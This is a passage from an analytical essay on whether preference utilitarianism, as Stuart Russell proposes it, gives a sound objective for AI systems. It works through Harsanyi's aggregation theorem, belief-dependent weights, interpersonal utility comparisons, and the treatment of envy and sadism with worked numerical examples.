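A machine at the other extreme gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Russell uses such a machine, Robbie, to illustrate what he calls the Somalia problem. Harriet comes home starving after missing lunch and asks Robbie to make dinner, but Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving.

If Robbie's help tonight is worth 1 to Harriet and 50 to someone facing famine, then by utilitarian standards he is right to leave. Russell objects that nobody would buy such a robot, so manufacturers would not build any and humanity would not benefit. This objection also appeals to consequences, and it implies that we satisfy the most preferences by building robots that do not always try to do so. Utilitarians can accept this, just as Hare accepted that parents should generally favor their own children. But then the robot is not a preference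 utilitarian, even if its designers are, and the first principle no longer describes its only objective.

Others would say that Robbie owes Harriet something, whatever the effect on sales. Roff notes that people commonly recognize special duties, such as those parents have to their children, and that a theory that weighs everyone's interests impartially cannot justify them.

Russell's suggested remedy is partial loyalty. Robbie would give Harriet's preferences extra weight, perhaps related to what she paid for him. In symbols, he would maximize

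λU_H + U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where U_H is Harriet's utility, U₁ to Uₙ are everyone else's, and λ is greater than 1. To keep him at home in the example, λ has to be more than 50.

Hanson points out in his review on Overcoming Bias that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. Suppose ten people are ahead of Robbie in the supermarket line and each takes two minutes to check out. If he goes to the front, Harriet gets her groceries 20 minutes sooner, and the ten others lose two minutes each, 20 in total. If everyone values a minute equally, a robot with λ = 1 is indifferent, and one with any larger λ has a reason to cut in. Robbie should also count people's annoyance. But if λ is 50, Harriet's 20 minutes count as 1,000, so he will stay in line only if cutting in would annoy each of the ten as much as losing 98 more minutes.

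A weight large enough to keep Robbie at home would therefore also lead him to harm other shoppers in the supermarket for Harriet's benefit. Most people would want him to favor Harriet in deciding whom to help but not whom to harm. In the comments below the review, one reader argued that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. Another replied that a utility function can treat gains and losses differently if it measures them from the status quo. The second reader is right about the mathematics, but the value of an outcome would then depend on where people started as well as on how well it satisfies their preferences, which departs from preference utilitarianism.

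Another drawback of tying λ to Robbie's price is that it gives more weight to the preferences of people who can afford expensive robots. Russell also suggests that robots could coordinate so they don't all go to Somalia at once. If relief work needed ten million robots out of a billion, only one owner in a hundred would have to cook. His most promising idea is that society should compensate Harriet for its claim on Robbie's services. Robbie might cook in the evening and do relief work overnight, in return for a subsidy on his price. This wouldn't require a large λ, but people would have to decide how many of Robbie's hours to buy, as they now decide how much foreign aid to fund through taxes.

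### Can bad consequences count against consequentialism?

Russell says consequentialism is hard to argue against because it is incoherent to object that it would have undesirable consequences. If following the theory leads to something terrible, someone must have misapplied it. Suppose Harriet wants to climb Everest. A crude consequentialist robot would carry her to the summit, but a well-designed one would recognize that she wants the challenge and help her prepare instead. This is a good answer to people who think consequentialists care only about the end result.

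Russell's defense of consequentialism does not answer an objection about distribution. Someone who thinks plan X is worse than plan Y because X leaves Bob with nothing is citing a bad consequence, which is coherent. They are objecting to sum-ranking, not to consequentialism. Russell accepts this kind of objection when he discusses utility monsters, imaginary beings whose enormous pleasures would entitle them to everyone else's resources. He concedes that consequentialism alone cannot help there, because the problem is how to measure the desirability of consequences.

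In a note that credits the philosopher Toby Ord, Russell adds that some people prefer to avoid severe inequality and that machines would count this preference. Suppose neither plan affects Carol directly, but she dislikes the inequality in plan X enough to reduce her utility by 4. The total for X falls to 12, and Y wins with 13. If her utility falls by only 2, X wins with 14. Bob's share then depends on how strongly Carol dislikes the inequality, which is an odd basis for a claim of justice.

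Objections based on rights are different again, because they don't depend on the consequences being bad. Gabriel gives the example of using an innocent person as a scapegoat to prevent violence. Someone can agree that this would be better for society as a whole and still think it wrong, so telling them that they have misjudged the consequences would not answer their objection.

Russell's reply concerns a similar case, in which a utilitarian takes one person's organs to save five others. He says such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so no utilitarian would consider it. That is convincing for a policy everyone knows about, but less so for a single secret act. Suppose the killing saves four lives on balance, and the fear it would cause if discovered is as bad as the loss of 1,000 lives. A machine that adds up these effects will refrain only if the probability of discovery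 is above 4/1,000, or 0.4 percent. Russell himself argues against loyal AI on the grounds that a capable machine would be good at avoiding detection.

Russell could give a better reply. Designers choose one rule for millions of machines and could hardly keep it secret, and people would live in fear if they knew that robots took organs whenever they could do so without being caught. Designers therefore have a consequentialist reason to build in an absolute prohibition. Harsanyi argued similarly for rule utilitarianism, in which people choose the moral rules with the best overall effects and then follow them. Russell also accepts moral rules as a practical aid, comparing them to a chess program's stored openings. Roff repeats a familiar objection that rule utilitarianism collapses, because a person who finds that breaking the rule would do more good has no utilitarian reason to keep it. Designers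 could avoid this problem by preventing the machine from reconsidering the rule, but it would then be following a prohibition that the first principle does not contain.

Promises raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. He thought the extra unit obviously did not justify breaking the promise. Russell would give some weight to the preferences of people who believe strongly in a moral rule, because they are unhappy when someone breaks it. His broad definition of a preference would let him count what they wanted even if they never found out about the broken promise and so were never unhappy. But he would still be counting how much people care about promises, whereas Ross thought that making a promise creates an obligation of its own. Russell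 is more convincing when he says that a broken rule cannot have infinite weight, since a robot that gave it infinite weight could never promise even to be home by six, because traffic might delay it.

Consequentialism may be able to accommodate all these objections. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that utility values can express any ethical system that ranks possible human histories completely and consistently. For example, a designer could give low utility to every history in which a robot breaks a promise. But suppose Robbie can stop two other robots from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. He should break it if his utility function counts all broken promises, because one is fewer than two, but he should keep it if the function counts only his own. The second function expresses the moral rule that most defenders of promises have in mind, and it isn't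 a sum of people's preferences. A consequentialism broad enough to include it would be hard to refute, but it would give Russell no reason to prefer utilitarian AI.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Gabriel also objects to welfarism. People have preferences about how others behave, including in their sexuality and private lives, and a machine that counts these preferences automatically could restrict other people's freedom. Suppose a relationship is worth 100 to each partner, and 30,000 strangers each disapprove of it by 0.01. The strangers' disapproval adds up to 300, which outweighs the couple's 200, so a machine that maximizes the sum would have a reason to break up the couple. The strangers need not be malicious, so Harsanyi's exclusion of malice might not protect the couple.

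In the exchange that Gardels published, Russell said that the right to life "trumps" religious belief. Gabriel, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, uses the same word for rights that override claims about total utility. If the right to life always takes precedence, as Russell says, it does so however many believers there are. Adding up preferences cannot guarantee this, because enough small preferences will outweigh any finite one.

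Gabriel would therefore combine a user's wishes with limits drawn from moral principles, such as Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel wants designers to look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than the one true moral theory. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also argues that principles should be chosen collectively, because otherwise some people would impose their views on the rest.

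Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor role-based standards that everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate, and such standards work well in Robbie's case. The standards for a household assistant might require him to make Harriet's dinner and forbid him to delay planes, while a relief agency's robot would go to Somalia. No single value of λ has to produce all three results. But the outcome depends on who negotiates. People facing famine have a large stake in what the world's robots do, and if only owners and manufacturers set the standards, Robbie will probably stay at home instead of helping them.

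## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding up people's preferences?

Russell's argument for adding people's utilities, instead of combining them in some other way, relies on a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi proved that if an agent choosing on behalf of a group meets a few conditions that seem hard to reject, it must be maximizing a weighted sum of the group members' utilities. The agent could be a government or, for Russell, a machine. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for other parts of their doctrine but took the adding for granted.

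### The theorem

Take a fixed group of n people and a set of lotteries over outcomes that affect them. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms.
2. The agent's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is indifferent too.

Let uᵢ be person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and W the agent's. Then there are weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

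W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + c

The constant never affects a choice. The third premise allows negative weights, so an agent that wanted Bob to do badly could satisfy it. Later versions of the theorem use a stronger premise, the Pareto condition, which requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This makes all the weights positive.

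Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit. Suppose a robot is handing out fruit to Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. Ann rates an apple at 0.6, and Bob rates a strawberry at 0.5. The robot rates coconuts for both at 0 on its own scale, and the question is how it should rate an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Bob.

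Imagine that the robot can toss a coin in either of two ways. It can give Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry on heads, and both of them coconuts on tails. Or it can give Ann the apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so the robot must be too:

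½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

The value of the apple and strawberry together is therefore the sum of their separate values. Ann is also indifferent between an apple and a 0.6 chance of a banana, so if Bob is getting a coconut anyway, the robot must value her apple at 0.6 times her banana. The same reasoning applies to Bob's strawberry. If the robot rates a banana for Ann alone at a and a banana for Bob alone at b, then

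W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6a + 0.5b

The premises rule out other ways of combining utilities that treat people alike. Consider a robot that adds the square roots of people's utilities. It can either give Alice a utility of 8 or toss a coin that gives her 16 or 0, and Bob gets 0 whatever happens. Alice and Bob are both indifferent, but the robot prefers the sure thing, because it values that at √8, or about 2.83, and the toss at ½ × √16 = 2.

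A robot that looks only at the worse-off person will give Alice and Bob 7 each rather than toss a coin that gives one of them 16 and the other 0. Both of them prefer the toss, because it is worth 8 to each on average. So a robot meant to satisfy people's preferences acts against the preferences of both.

An egalitarian can reply that, however attractive the toss looks beforehand, it is certain to leave somebody with nothing. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries.

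### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose a hospital robot must allocate one kidney, which Alice and Bob need equally. A transplant is worth 1 to each and going without is worth 0. Giving the kidney to Alice yields a total of 1, and tossing a coin yields an expected total of ½ + ½ = 1, so a robot that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between the two. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", a phrase that *Fairness and risk attitudes* quotes. The robot can't prefer the toss without violating the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

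The usual reply is that "Alice gets the kidney" is an incomplete description, because getting it by winning a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favoritism. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of each outcome and shows that a sum of utilities can then avoid Diamond's criticism. Russell's definition of a preference allows this, since people can care about how a machine reaches its decisions. If Alice and Bob each value the fairness of the toss at 0.05, the total utility of tossing is 1.1, and the robot will toss.

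However, it will do so only because they care. If Bob has been passed over so often that he no longer minds, the robot has no reason to avoid passing him over again. The new descriptions also make the theorem harder to prove, because the fruit argument combined any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob, and it is logically impossible for Alice and Bob to both win the same toss.

Dropping the independence axiom for the robot causes a different problem. Suppose the robot adds the square roots of people's *expected* utilities. It values the toss at 2 × √½, or about 1.41, and picking Alice at 1, so it tosses, and Alice wins. But giving her the kidney is still worth 1 and another toss is still worth 1.41, so the robot will keep tossing forever unless it takes into account that Bob has had his chance. A sensible robot would do that, but it would then be treating the history as part of the outcome,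 much as Karni proposes.

### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the fruit example, a robot with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 satisfies every premise. So does a household robot that counts its owner's preferences fifty times as much as a stranger's. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a *weighted* utilitarianism.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He thought a moral judgment is the preference someone would have if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. If there are n people, that person's expected utility is (1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ. This is the average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum if the population is fixed. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes him as saying the conclusion needs no additional ethical postulates.

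But the equal chance is an ethical assumption. A rich person who knows who they are violates no axiom of expected utility theory by declining to imagine being poor. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement that was best for its worst-off members. Rawls could reach this conclusion only by departing from expected utility theory, so Harsanyi has the stronger argument if one accepts his axioms.

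Even if someone agrees to weight Ann and Bob equally, "equal weights" has a definite meaning only if their utilities are already in the same units. Doubling every number on Ann's scale and halving her weight leaves all the robot's choices the same.

### Is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may measure something other than well-being.

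Suppose a person with well-being w has utility u = √w. One policy gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other 0. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both policies total 10. But the sum of utilities is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, for the equal policy and √10 + 0, or about 3.16, for the unequal one. An agent that maximizes this sum would even choose 4 units each over the unequal policy, although that lowers total well-being to 8. This agent satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and yet favors the worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism.

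Someone with this utility function is cautious about their own well-being. They are indifferent between 4 units for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, because √4 = ½ × √16. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. It supports utilitarianism about well-being only if people are risk-neutral about their own well-being. The two concede that such neutrality seems implausible at first, since it would make "double or quits" with one's whole well-being as good as keeping what one has.

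Harsanyi accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" in a reply that Greaves quotes. He said Sen would have people choose policies by adding up utilities, as utilitarians do, while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be moved by it. She thinks that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her comparison with boxes, where "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. Harsanyi picked one reasonable measure, and utilitarianism is true on that measure if his premises are true. Sen thought people could judge the size of gains in well-being by introspection, without lotteries.

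If everyone has the same attitude to risk, this dispute makes little difference to what a machine does, because it will maximize the same sum either way. The dispute matters more when attitudes differ. Suppose a machine has 16 units of well-being to divide between Alice, who is neutral about risk, and Bob, who is cautious. Their utilities both run from 0 to 1, with w/16 for Alice and √w/4 for Bob, where w is the number of units each receives. An equal split yields a sum of about 1.21, but the sum is largest when Alice gets 12 units and Bob gets 4, which yields 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The machine would therefore give Bob a third as much well-being as Alice only because he is more cautious about risk.

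Most people would call that unfair. It violates Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Here, the sum falls to about 1.12 if Alice and Bob trade places. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given the rest of the theorem, impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which they find very implausible. Since real people's attitudes to risk differ, a machine that takes their preferences as given cannot also be impartial about their well-being. Russell can consistently answer that his machine is meant to be impartial between preferences, but that answer would not satisfy Bob.

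### When people disagree about the facts

The theorem also requires everyone to assign the same probabilities to what might happen. *Human Compatible* calls this a crucial assumption that Harsanyi left unstated, and says it isn't true even of siblings.

Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that Harsanyi's conclusion can fail when people have different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the color. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the promise.

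No fixed weights would lead the robot to keep this promise. If Alice has between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, the robot will always split the cake. If she has more than two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its color, and if she has less than a third, Bob gets it all.

Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change as the robot learns. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) develop the result and test it in a simulation. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, one that can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another, when each person judges by their own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened.

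Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Bob. Dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives Alice a new weight of about 0.82 and Bob about 0.18. If it stays dry, Alice's weight falls to about 0.11 and Bob's rises to about 0.89. When people agree about the probabilities, all the weights change by the same factor, so the robot can use fixed weights as Harsanyi supposed.

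In the simulation, a robot crossed a frozen lake for two owners who wanted it to reach different goals. One believed that its moves always succeeded, and the other believed that one in five would fail. On a lake where every move succeeded, the robot first headed for the second owner's goal, then turned toward the first owner's after eight successes in a row. On a slippery lake, its first move failed. The first owner's weight immediately dropped to zero, because that owner had considered a failure impossible.

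Russell admits that the formula sounds inegalitarian but thinks any parent will recognize it. In his example, Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. A robot looking after them can make both happy by promising the movies if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. This example makes the formula look better than it is, because rain spoils a trip to the beach. The promise would be sensible even if the robot ignored the children's forecasts. The cake is a better test because its color has no bearing on who should eat it.

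Alice and Bob both like the robot's promise about the cake only because they disagree about the odds, which at least one of them has misjudged. Their expectations add up to 54, but the promise always delivers a total of 30, while splitting the cake would deliver 40. A machine designed to satisfy their preferences as far as possible would therefore split it. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that the Pareto condition is inappropriate for such cases. People are the authority on their own tastes, but their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. Splitting the cake also better satisfies Alice and Bob's true preferences in Harsanyi's sense, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts.

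The shifting weights are easier to defend as the terms of a contract. Critch mainly wanted to make it attractive for countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and each country will join only if it expects to gain. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still do not want to revise their own, so those who sign are knowingly making a bet.

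Most of humanity has not. Someone who trusts a bad forecast because of poor schooling or propaganda would lose influence over matters that have nothing to do with the weather. The losses also compound. After a second day of rain with the same forecasts, Alice's weight would be about 0.95. This rule is unfair for a machine that serves everyone, and it may also be unstable. Desai and colleagues note that people who see themselves losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

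### Can anyone compare Alice's utility with Bob's?

Adding utilities with equal weights requires a common scale, and many economists have denied that one exists. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone being able to tell. Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. Russell illustrates the difficulty with Alice, who might value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. In either case she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices look the same.

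Russell is less pessimistic. If Alice and Bob smile, smack their lips and show similar brain responses over a lollipop, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a million times more. He also suggests comparing lollipops and pinpricks with something everyone has in roughly equal amounts, such as time, and the unit could be five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad prior beliefs about the scales and refine them by observation.

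This is a good answer to Jevons's thousandfold differences. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons on grounds of common sense, and proposes Edgeworth's smallest perceivable increase in happiness as a unit. But smiles, brain activity and perceivable increments are evidence about feelings, and Russell's preferences cover much more than feelings. A mother may have a preference about her children's lives after her death, but she will feel no pleasure when it is satisfied. Daniel Hausman's argument, summarized in *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, makes the same distinction between how well the world matches what two people prefer and how well off they are. The airport lounge example doesn't help either, unless five minutes matter equally to both travelers.

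A machine also cannot learn the scale of each person's utilities from choices alone. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 1,000 changes none of her choices, so watching her choose for a lifetime will not change the machine's beliefs about her scale. Her smiles are informative only if designers assume some relation between smiling and strength of preference. Armstrong and Mindermann found that separating one person's preferences from their mistakes also requires assumptions.

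A broad prior also makes the weight given to each person depend on whose units the machine uses. Suppose it assigns equal probability to Alice's scale being the same as Bob's and to its being ten times as large. If it measures in Bob's units, Alice's scale averages (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, so her preferences count 5.5 times as much as his. If it measures in Alice's units, Bob's scale averages (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so her preferences count only about 1.8 times as much as his, even though the probabilities are the same. To get a single answer, designers have to choose a unit that belongs to neither person, and that choice affects how much each of them receives.

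Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his premises must act *as if* they could compare different people's utilities, just as a rational gambler acts as if they had definite probabilities. In the fruit example, the robot does this when it rates a banana for Ann at a and a banana for Bob at b. Harsanyi's argument explains why a machine must make these comparisons, but not how to make them correctly.

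### Utility monsters and common scales

If we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, adding them up may have unwelcome results. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more pleasure from resources than anyone else does. A machine that maximizes the sum would take resources from everyone else and give them to the monster.

A utility monster need not be extreme, because differences in scale that Russell might consider modest could justify enormous inequality. Suppose one person's scale is ten times as large as another's, and both get less from each additional unit of wealth, as Bernoulli assumed. If benefit grows with the logarithm of wealth, the sum is largest when the first person has ten times as much wealth as the second. If benefit grows with the square root of wealth, the first person gets a hundred times as much.

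Russell considers the reply that no people are utility monsters, but doubts that it is enough. He writes that humans are utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, and that public policy pays little attention to what rats prefer. If utility scales can differ between species, they might also differ between people.

His other suggestion is to say "Tough luck!" and treat everyone as having the same scale even if they don't. One way to do this, described in a note in *Human Compatible*, is to set immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1 for each person. The monster's happiest life then counts for no more than anyone else's, however intense its pleasures are.

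This scale introduces its own distortions. Suppose Harriet would put up with 10,000 pinpricks to have the happiest possible life instead of dying now, while a weary old man would put up with only 100. If every pinprick is equally bad for the person who feels it, each one lowers Harriet's utility by 0.0001 and the old man's by 0.01. The machine would let Harriet suffer 99 pinpricks to spare him one, because he has less desire to live.

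Economists have also studied a more general method, relative utilitarianism, which gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. It favors people with a single consuming wish. If Carol cares only about whether her team wins a trophy, the trophy is worth 1 to her. If Dan cares equally about ten things, and his health is one of them, his health is worth 0.1. A machine that had to choose between them would secure the trophy. The scale also depends on which outcomes the designers include, since adding one that Dan would love reduces the value of everything else he wants. (People who know the method may exaggerate their wishes, as voters sometimes do.)

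Equal ranges can still be reasonable, for much the same reason as giving each person one vote. But designers who choose them for that reason are relying on a principle of political equality, and can no longer claim that the sum measures how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

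## Should cruel and envious preferences count?

People often worry that machines learning from human behavior will learn to behave badly. *Human Compatible* answers that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. A machine that watched an official take bribes, for example, would not learn to take them. Russell says a machine could even learn the preferences of sadistic demons without behaving like them.

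This answer works when the harm is only a means to something else, as it was for the official, but not when someone wants the harm itself. If Robbie's only objective is to realize a sadistic Harriet's preferences, he will look for ways to hurt people on her behalf, even though he would not come to enjoy suffering himself. *David Althaus's Shortform* similarly warns that solving AI alignment will not necessarily lead to utopia, because some people are sadists or psychopaths. A machine that serves everyone is safer because it also counts the victims' preferences, but how well this protects them depends on how everyone's preferences add up.

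### What kindness costs Bob

Russell divides a person's preferences into those about their own intrinsic well-being, such as warmth and safety, and those about other people's. (He notes that economists dispute whether the two separate neatly.) If w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's intrinsic well-being, their utilities are

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

The caring factor C_AB measures how much Alice cares about Bob. If it is positive, she will give up some of her own well-being to help him. If it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from his losses, which Russell calls negative altruism. Robbie maximizes the sum:

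U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

Suppose Alice's caring factor is 0 and Bob's is 0.5. They share 10 units of resources, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share. If Alice gets a units, the sum of their utilities is 1.5 log a + log(10 − a). This is largest when 1.5/a = 1/(10 − a), so Alice, who is selfish, gets 6 units and Bob, who cares about her, gets 4.

Russell expects some readers to find this kind of result unfair, but replies that Bob may still be happier overall because he also benefits from Alice's well-being. With natural logarithms, Bob's utility in this example is 2.28 and Alice's is 1.79. If Bob resented the gap, Russell says, the model would need another term for his resentment. Without one, Bob is content with the outcome and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, as he might if she were his newborn daughter.

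The claim about transfers is wrong in this example. If Alice gives Bob one unit, so that each has 5, Bob's utility rises to 2.41. At the split with the largest total utility, a tiny transfer leaves the total almost unchanged, so if selfish Alice loses by it, Bob must gain. The only exception is when Alice already has everything.

Bob would also not have given Alice the sixth unit himself, because he prefers the even split. Robbie gives it to her because her well-being counts once in her own preferences and again, at half weight, in Bob's. Bob would be better off if he could hide his kindness from Robbie.

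### Why envy works like sadism

Now suppose that Bob does not care about Alice, and that she is a sadist with a caring factor of −0.5 toward him. The sum is w_A + 0.5w_B, so she gets about 6.67 units and he gets 3.33. Bob still gets a share because his own well-being counts in full and Alice's malice cancels only half of it. But if 100 people each have a caring factor of −0.02 toward Bob, his well-being has a total weight of 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1, and Robbie can increase the sum by hurting him.

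Russell thinks negative altruism is common, mainly because of envy and what he calls pride, the pleasure of being ahead of someone else. Suppose Alice's envy has strength E and makes her unhappy in proportion to Bob's lead over her. Her utility is then

w_A − E(w_B − w_A) = (1 + E)w_A − E w_B

Bob's well-being now has a negative coefficient in Alice's utility, just as it does for a sadist. If E is 0.5 and Bob is still indifferent to Alice, the sum is 1.5w_A + 0.5w_B. Alice gets 7.5 units, more than the sadist got, because envy also increases the weight on her own well-being. Pride has the same effect. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified, since people usually envy what they can see, such as status and possessions, rather than how well someone's life is going.

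To show how strong such feelings can be, he repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs. A farmer in Bangladesh had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. He told Sachs that he was fairly happy, because his neighbor had lost a wife and all his children. One secondhand remark by a bereaved man is weak evidence, but experiments provide better evidence. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research on "money burning" games, in which some players accept a cost to make others worse off.

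Envy and pride also drive people to pursue what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods in 1977, which are valued partly because others lack them. Russell's examples include an Olympic medal, an education and an accent. Suppose the extra work needed for a bigger house would lower Alice's well-being by 1 unit, her pride in the house would raise it by 3, and Bob's envy would lower his by 3. A robot loyal only to Alice would help her get the house, because she gains 2. A robot that counts everyone's feelings would calculate a total loss of 1, and so would a robot that ignores pride and envy.

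Counting envy doesn't have to encourage people to compete for status, as long as the machine counts everyone's envy. If Alice and Bob envy each other equally, the envy terms cancel in the sum and each gets 5 units. But if only one of them is envious, counting envy rewards that person.

### Care and envy in the same person

To ignore envy, a machine must be able to identify it. If Alice both cares about Bob and envies him, her utility is (1 + E)w_A + (C − E)w_B, where C is her caring factor and E is her envy factor. If C is 0.8 and E is 0.2, her utility is 1.2w_A + 0.6w_B, so Bob's well-being matters half as much to her as her own. With a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy, her utility would be w_A + 0.5w_B. The first formula is 1.2 times the second, so she would make the same choices. A machine that observes only her net concern for Bob therefore cannot distinguish strong care mixed with envy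 from weaker care.

The difference matters once the machine removes the envy. If Bob is selfish, the Alice who cares strongly about him gets about 3.6 of the 10 units, and the Alice who cares less gets 4. The machine would have to treat two people differently even though they always make the same choices.

Care and envy often occur together. A comment on the forum post *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who likes a friend but feels envious when the friend wins an award. It cites Abraham Tesser and colleagues (1988), who wrote that when someone outperforms us at something we care about, the threat to our self-evaluation is greater the closer we are to them. A machine could perhaps use this to measure envy by comparing how Alice reacts when Bob succeeds in her own field and in one she doesn't care about. It would have to assume that she cares about him equally in both cases.

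Dworkin argues in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that some motives cannot be separated even with unlimited information. People who object to explicit posters in the street may both dislike how the posters look and condemn the people who enjoy them, and our vocabulary for motives is too crude to separate the two. He suggests a rule that nobody should suffer serious damage from a legal restriction whose justification depends on such mixed preferences. A similar rule for Robbie could limit how much Bob loses because of Alice's feelings about him, without requiring Robbie to measure her envy.

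### Harsanyi's exclusion and Russell's doubts

Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even when they are a person's true preferences. He thought utilitarian duties come from goodwill toward everyone, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

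Harsanyi's argument does not justify excluding every sadistic preference. If a sadist wants to watch violent films made with actors, satisfying that preference hurts nobody, and goodwill seems to be a reason to satisfy it. A rule against helping people hurt others would fit the argument better than a rule against counting sadistic pleasure at all.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says it seems reasonable for designers to put a cautious "thumb on the scales" against negative altruism. In his slides, he goes further and proposes to "zero out" such preferences, including pride and envy. He is more hesitant about those two in the book, because they are so widespread that ignoring them could have large effects, and because they may be essential to self-esteem. He also cites social identity theorists, who think people's self-esteem depends partly on how their group ranks against others.

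Another reason to hesitate is that envy and resentment of unfairness may have the same formula. Bob might resent getting only 4 units because he thinks the division is unfair, and the obvious way to add his resentment to the model is the term −E(w_A − w_B), which is the envy formula with the names exchanged. If E is 0.25, Bob's utility becomes 1.25w_B + 0.25w_A. The sum of the two utilities is then 1.25w_A + 1.25w_B, and Alice and Bob get 5 units each. If the machine ignores resentment, as Harsanyi recommended, Bob gets only 4 again.

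Russell therefore cannot answer the charge of unfairness by adding a term for Bob's resentment if the machine will set that term to zero. Designers could tell the machine to count resentment of injustice but not envy, but they would then have to decide what is unjust.

### External preferences

Dworkin proposed a different rule for which preferences to exclude. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that equal consideration requires us to count only personal preferences, because otherwise some people count twice. Under this rule, my wish to be rich counts, but my wish that you be poor does not.

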